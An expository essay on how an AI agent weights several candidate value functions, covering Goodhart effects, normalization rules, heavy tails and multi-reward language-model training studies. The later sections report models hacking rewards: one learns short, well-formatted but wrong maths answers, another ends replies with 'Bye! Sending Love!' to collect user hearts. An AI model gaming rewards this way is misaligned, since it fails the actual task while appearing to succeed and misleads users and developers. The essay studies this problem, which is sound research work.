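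An agent with one set of beliefs and several candidate value functions has nobody to bet with. The color of the cake should therefore affect the agent's weights only if that color was more likely under one value function than under another, as it would be if a person who judges by U would have ordered a red cake.

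## What the choice of weights does under strong optimization

Once an agent has its weights, from a posterior or from any other rule, how much they matter depends on how hard it optimizes. Suppose developers train a language model to choose between A and C. The model starts with an even chance of each, and training rewards a high weighted sum but penalizes departures from the starting behavior. The best policy then gives each option a probability proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If a point of V counts for 0.12 points of U, C scores 13 and A scores 12.4. If it counts for 0.105, A scores 12.1 and C scores 11.5. The chance of C is then:

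| Penalty λ | V's relative weight is 0.12 | V's relative weight is 0.105 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 | 65% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% |

The difference between the two weights has little effect under a strong penalty but determines nearly every choice under a weak one. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves this more generally. If two sets of weights favor different outputs, then once the penalty is weak enough, a model trained on one set scores strictly lower under the other than a system that applies the weights only after training, when it selects among outputs.

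### A robot that serves one reward forever

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that starts in the middle of three squares and can move one square per turn. One reward function gives 1 for every turn in the left square, and another gives 1 for every turn in the right square. The robot has 50.1% credence in the left-hand reward and 49.9% in the right-hand one, and it can't learn more. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever.

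This looks like a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Armstrong argues that the policy is nevertheless optimal whichever reward one cares about, if we judge it before anyone knows the credences. Suppose a designer cares only about the right-hand reward and thinks it equally likely to be the more or the less probable one. This designer expects a reward on half of all turns if the robot serves the more probable reward, but on only a quarter if it walks back and forth, because it then spends only a quarter of its turns in the right square.

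Walking back and forth is a poor compromise, though, because a robot with a fixed number of turns could instead spend the first half on the left and the second half on the right, losing only the one turn it takes to cross. The argument shows that serving one reward is no worse than splitting the turns like this, but it hardly shows that it is better. As Armstrong notes, serving the less probable reward, or one picked at random, would look just as good beforehand.

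Armstrong then lists conditions under which the same behavior would be disastrous. The designer may have reason to expect the right function to receive the lower probability. Learning methods tend to favor simple functions, and what people want is complicated, so the right function may start with a low prior or be missing from the candidates.

The right function may also be harder to satisfy than the other candidates. Among a thousand candidates, a few will be easy to score highly on, and an optimizer maximizing a weighted sum will put most of its effort into those. Armstrong compares this to the winner's curse in auctions and thinks that normalization removes the problem entirely but introduces small distortions.

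Following only the most probable function is also a mistake, though it looks harmless in the robot's case. Suppose the robot can also reach a square worth 0.7 on the left-hand reward and 0.5 on the right-hand one, or a square with those values swapped. The weighted sum favors one of these mixed squares whenever the credence in the left-hand reward is between 37.5% and 62.5%, but a robot that followed only the more probable function would choose neither.

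Conflict between the functions makes things worse. If some square is worth 1.5 on the left-hand reward and −0.1 on the right-hand one, the robot goes there when the left-hand reward has 50.1% of the weight, and it does worse on the right-hand reward than if it had stayed put.

Finally, the true rewards may have diminishing returns that the candidates leave out. Armstrong supposes that after n turns in a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(ln n + 1). A robot that discounts the future then returns to both squares infinitely often, however lopsided its credences, but it may take a very long time before it first switches. If we ignore travel between the squares, a robot with 10% credence in the right-hand reward first leaves the left square after about 3,000 turns. With 1% credence, it leaves after about 4 × 10⁴² turns.

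All this assumes that the robot can't find out which reward is right. Rohin Shah notes in a comment that when it can, it should almost always learn first.

### Curved frontiers and flat ones

Armstrong expects small errors in the weights to have small effects when the Pareto frontier is round, but to move the outcome from one end of the frontier to the other when it is flat. A simple family of cases shows how quickly the effect of these errors grows as the frontier flattens.

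An agent divides a budget between two functions. If it spends a share s on the first, the values are sᵃ and (1 − s)ᵃ, where a lies between 0 and 1. Returns diminish quickly when a is small and hardly at all when it is close to 1. With weights w and 1 − w, the agent maximizes

w · sᵃ + (1 − w) · (1 − s)ᵃ.

At the best split, a little more spending must add as much on one side as on the other, so

w · a · sᵃ⁻¹ = (1 − w) · a · (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹,

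and rearranging gives

s/(1 − s) = (w/(1 − w))^(1/(1 − a)).

The exponent 1/(1 − a) measures how strongly the split responds to the weights. It is 2 when a is 0.5, 10 when a is 0.9, and 100 when a is 0.99. If w is 0.6, the weights are in a ratio of 1.5, and the results are:

| a | Budget share of the favored function | Value on the other, as a share of its maximum | Total lost if the weights should have been equal |
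|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 55% | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 3% | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% | 0.7% |

With Armstrong's 50.1%, the favored function gets 51% of the budget when a is 0.9 and 98% when a is 0.999.

The last column rises and then falls. On a nearly flat frontier, the wrong weights give one function almost nothing, but they barely reduce the total, because nearly every split has the same total. If only one of the functions is right, the loss can still be large, because the agent may have given everything to the other.

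Flat frontiers are normal for many learning agents. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, these descriptions form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, and expected reward is linear on it. An agent that maximizes a weighted sum of rewards can therefore always pick a corner. Small changes in the weights usually don't change its choice, but occasionally one makes it jump to another corner.

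Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments. They built each proxy reward by averaging the true reward with a random reward function, so in effect they varied the weight on a wrong function. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agent optimized the proxy harder.

### What a wrong weight can cost

There is a limit on the damage that wrong weights can do. Let v(x) be the list of an option's values on all the functions, let w* be the right weights, and let w be the weights the agent uses. The agent chooses x, but x* is best under the right weights. The loss is

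L = w* · (v(x*) − v(x)),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Since x is best under w, we know that w · (v(x*) − v(x)) is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the right side can't make that side smaller, so

L ≤ (w* − w) · (v(x*) − v(x)) ≤ |w* − w| · D,

where D is the largest distance between the value lists of any two attainable options. The last step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which such a product never exceeds the product of the two lengths. The loss is therefore at most the error in the weights times the spread of what the agent can attain.

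In the running example, suppose U has weight 1 and V should have weight 0.2, but the agent uses 0.1. It picks A, which is worth 14 under the right weights, instead of C, which is worth 21, so the loss is 7. The bound is the error in the weight, 0.1, times the distance between the two options furthest apart, C and E, which is about 100. This gives a bound of about 10.

A more powerful agent can reach outcomes whose values differ more, so D grows, and so does the bound on the loss. If greater power multiplied every value in the table by a thousand, the loss would be 7,000, but the agent would still get two thirds of the best total. The loss grows as a share of the best total only when greater power multiplies some functions' values by more than others.

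On a round frontier, the loss is smaller than the bound. When a is 0.5 in the budget example, the frontier is a quarter circle and the proportional loss is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists of weights. Halving a small angle therefore cuts the loss to about a quarter. On a frontier with corners, as in the running example, halving the error in the weights may not reduce the loss unless it changes the choice.

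### As the budget grows

Suppose an agent has a budget of R and gives equal credence to two value functions. If it spends x on the first and the rest on the second, the value is ln(1 + x) on the first and R − x on the second.

If the log function has weight 1 and the linear function has a fixed weight of 0.01, the agent spends on the log function until one more unit would add only 0.01. That happens when 1/(1 + x) = 0.01, so x is 99, whatever the budget. Range normalization divides the functions by ln(1 + R) and R, which leads to x = R/ln(1 + R) − 1. Nash's rule, with a disagreement point of zero on both functions, maximizes ln(1 + x) · (R − x). For equal variance, the table counts every split of the budget equally. The log function's share of the budget is:

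| Rule | R = 100 | R = 10,000 | R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 0.01 on the linear function | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Equal range | 21% | 11% | 7% |
| Equal variance | 32% | 29% | 29% |
| Nash bargaining from zero | 23% | 12% | 8% |

As the budget grows, an agent using the fixed weight goes from giving the linear function almost nothing to giving it almost everything. The value on the log function falls from 99.8% of its maximum to a third. Under equal ranges, that value rises from 67% of the maximum to 81%, even though the log function's share of the budget falls, because a smaller share of a larger budget is enough to do well on it.

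The two functions rank the splits in opposite orders, so under the Borda rule every split ties at equal credences, and any difference in credence gives the whole budget to the more probable function. In a parliament with proportional chances voting, both sides gain from any deal that gives the log function between 9% and 50% of a budget of 100, or between 0.1% and 50% of a budget of 1,000,000. The split within the range depends on how the delegates bargain.

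The shift under the fixed weight is a mistake only if the weight is wrong. If a unit of linear value is worth 0.01 units of log value, an agent with a large budget should spend nearly all of it on the linear function. But an agent may have picked the weight because it gave sensible results with a small budget. For example, if it normalizes by range at R = 100 and keeps those scales, it will still spend only 20.7 units on the log function when its budget is 1,000,000, which is 0.002% of the total.

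Renormalizing as the budget grows prevents this but wastes value, as resetting the scales did after news about the size of the universe. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent gets 100 units or 1,000,000, and the agent will normalize by range after the toss. It would then spend 20.7 units on the log function if the budget is small and about 72,400 if it is large. If it instead planned to spend all of the small budget on the log function and to move 100 units of the large budget from the log function to the linear one, it would gain about 1.5 points on the log function and 21 on the linear one, summed over the two outcomes.

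### Heavy tails

A function can also come to dominate the agent's choice when the agent searches through more options without gaining resources. This happens if the function's values have a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are rare but not nearly as rare as under a bell curve.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* studies a score that is the sum of an option's true value and an independent error. If both have light tails, each further increase in either one is much rarer than the last, so a very high score most likely comes from both being fairly high. With heavy tails, an even higher value is only slightly rarer than a very high one, so almost all of a very high score most likely comes from just one of the two. The post states a theorem that if the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of the selected option returns to that of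 a random option as selection gets stronger.

The same mathematics applies if we replace the true value and the error with two candidate value functions. Suppose the values on one follow a bell curve, the values on the other follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the agent scales both to a standard deviation of 1. The two distributions are similar for ordinary options, and even the cutoff for the top 1% is 2.3 on the first function and 2.6 on the second. But the cutoff for the top millionth is 4.8 on the first and 60 on the second.

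When one value function is heavy-tailed and the other follows a bell curve, the top millionth of options by total score will average less than 0.1 on the bell-curve function. If both functions followed bell curves, the top millionth would average about 3.5 on each. The heavy-tailed function dominates the choice, much as in fanaticism, even though nothing about it looked extreme when the agent set the scales.

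Renormalizing the two functions to have equal ranges over the wider search would limit the influence of the one with the larger range. Among a million options, that function's range is typically more than ten times the other's, so renormalizing would cut its relative weight to less than a tenth of its original value. But the lower weight would also apply to choices among ordinary options, where the original scales had seemed right.

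The theorem assumes independence and treats optimization as simple selection. The post acknowledges that real training fits neither assumption well. For instance, plans with unusually large effects are likely to vary more on every function.

### Language models trained on several rewards

An early study, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023), trained GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, to continue conversations. One reward compared a reply's wording with that of a reference reply, and the other compared their intents, such as asking or informing. An average of other measures of the text's quality and variety stood in for human judgment. When the model was trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell. When both rewards were considered together, the average peaked at a different pair of reward values from the two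 at which it had peaked separately.

Training past these points makes the output worse, so the best fixed weights depend on how long training lasts. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore gave each reward a target near its turning point and let the weights change during training. In the version that did best at the end of training, a reward's weight rises while the reward is below its target and can become negative once the reward exceeds it. This version beat the best fixed weights from ten trial runs and was more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets set 10% too high or too low gave worse results. The method's main weakness is that it needs some access to the evaluation it is meant to improve.

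Meta tested the effect of one weight on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They added a third reward, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, that predicted whether a user would react with a heart. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, users gave 9.7% more hearts than the baseline at a weight of 0.1 and 28% more at 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell, more so at the higher weight, and safety scores fell by a similar amount at both. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model kept ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

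Later work looks at why a reward can fall when its weight is positive. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove that a small training step raises a reward if, across the model's current answers, its covariance with the weighted sum is positive, and lowers it if the covariance is negative. For two rewards with weights w₁ and w₂, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the first reward falls when

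w₁σ₁ + ρw₂σ₂ < 0.

With equal weights and a correlation of −0.5 between two rewards, optimizing the weighted sum lowers the first reward at first if the second's standard deviation is more than twice as large. If the developers equalize the variances, as Ichihara and colleagues did, neither of two equally weighted rewards can fall at first, though one of three still can. The covariance changes as the model changes, so a reward may rise early in training and fall later.

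Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method while the other two rewards improved. On a slightly larger Qwen3 model, all three improved together under most methods, but not under fixed weights. Their own method raises a reward's weight when its covariance gets too low. Compared with fixed weights, it reduced the fall in accuracy on a mathematics test from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435.

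In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. Once such answers dominated, few correct ones remained for training to reinforce.

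Their remedy raises a reward's weight when the reward lags behind the others, fluctuates, or stops improving. On three mathematics benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Fixed, with double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.1 |
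| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

With equal fixed weights, training made the model much worse at mathematics. Doubling the weight on accuracy improved all three scores, so training with equal weights did not maximize even the unweighted average. The adaptive weights gave the lowest average of the three trained models, and were better than the doubled weight only if a point of accuracy is worth more than about 3.7 points of format or length. Most developers would surely accept that, but it is a value judgment and does not follow from the training data.

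In another experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions with citations, and adaptive weights scored higher than equal fixed weights on both measures. Correctness was 65.7 with adaptive weights and 37.4 with fixed ones, and the citation scores were 85.4 and 81.0. The choice made little difference when the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which largely rise together. The same model then averaged 81.6 with adaptive weights and 81.0 with fixed ones.

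In the mathematics test, normalizing each reward separately and weighting them equally raised accuracy to 52.5, still below the untrained model. Adaptive weights raised it to 57.2. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also found that adjusting the weights during training beat several sets of fixed weights, and that the weight on accuracy, the harder objective, kept growing. Like Nash's rule, such methods give more weight to objectives where gains have been small. They would do this even if the reward were badly designed, and Yuan and colleagues warn that their method does not check whether the rewards are any good.

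### Worst cases and thresholds

An agent that distrusts its weights could plan for the worst case across its candidate functions, as the robots in inverse reward design did. This *maximin* rule needs no credences, but it needs a common scale. In the budget example, an agent that compares raw points spends 95% of a budget of 100 on the log function, and more than 99.99% of a budget of 1,000,000, because the log function can never score above 14 and so is nearly always the lower one. If the agent normalizes by range first, the log function's share is 27% of the smaller budget and 14% of the larger. In the running example, maximin after range normalization selects a lottery with a 53% chance of A, the same as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

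Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to a whole class of functions. They start with a proxy reward and a reference policy, and assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy across the situations the reference policy gets into. They also give every candidate the same mean and standard deviation over those situations, which is variance normalization with the reference policy supplying the measure. In units of that standard deviation, the worst-case gain over the reference policy is

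r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where g is the gain on the proxy and χ² measures how far the new policy's behavior departs from the reference. If r is 0.7, g is 1 and χ² is 2, the result is about −0.01, so the policy might do slightly worse than the reference. If χ² is only 1, the policy is certain to gain at least 0.7.

Liu, Sun and Zheng note that the shared mean and standard deviation have no effect on which policy is best, but this is true only because all the candidates share them. If the candidates had different standard deviations, those with the largest would tend to determine the worst case.

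Across tests that included simulated traffic control and pandemic policy, their method had better worst-case results than an earlier one and stayed competitive on the true rewards. But nothing constrains a candidate in situations the reference policy never reaches, so the agent has to assume those situations might be arbitrarily bad. To limit this caution, the researchers also tried a version that considers only candidates that are weighted sums of known features.

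Setting a minimum for each function is another cautious approach. Suppose a designer wants Armstrong's robot to spend at least 40% of its turns in each outer square. Unless the weights are equal, a robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum stays in one square, and even with equal weights it gains nothing by switching. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no linear combination of the rewards produces the policy a designer wants. Its method changes the weights as the agent acts and includes them in what the agent observes, so that the agent can turn to whichever reward is below its minimum. Each minimum is in its own function's units, so the functions need no common scale, but someone has to choose the minimums.

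### When the right function is missing

No choice of weights helps if the right function is not among the candidates. A commenter on *All I know is Goodhart*, another of Armstrong's posts, gives an example. The true value is x + 2y, but y has always been 10, so the agent knows only that x is good. Raising x from 2 to 10 raises the true value from 22 to 30. But x and y draw on the same resources and can't add up to more than 20, so raising x to 20 forces y down to 0, and the true value drops to 20. Any candidate that depends only on x and always increases with x leads to this result, and so does any positively weighted sum of such candidates.

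Adding the right function with a small credence may not be enough either. If the agent has credence p in x + 2y and puts the rest on x alone, it maximizes x + 2py, so it gives all its resources to x until p reaches 50%. If both goods had square-root returns, y would get about 4% of the resources even at a credence of 10%.

Worst-case methods have the same gap, since the guarantee that Liu, Sun and Zheng prove covers only functions in their set. Their version with known features did best on worst cases built from the proxy's own features. It did worse when they used the true reward's features instead, some of which were absent from training.

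In a post, Armstrong considers an agent that knows only that its proxy is imperfect. If every possible error is as likely as its exact opposite, the expected error is zero for every policy, and the agent maximizes the proxy as before. If the agent also knows that maximizing the proxy would be worse, by the true function, than some ordinary default policy, this rules out some errors and can change its choice. But as another commenter objected, the agent may then find a different policy that scores almost as well on the proxy and is just as bad, because its extra information is only about the policy it rejected.
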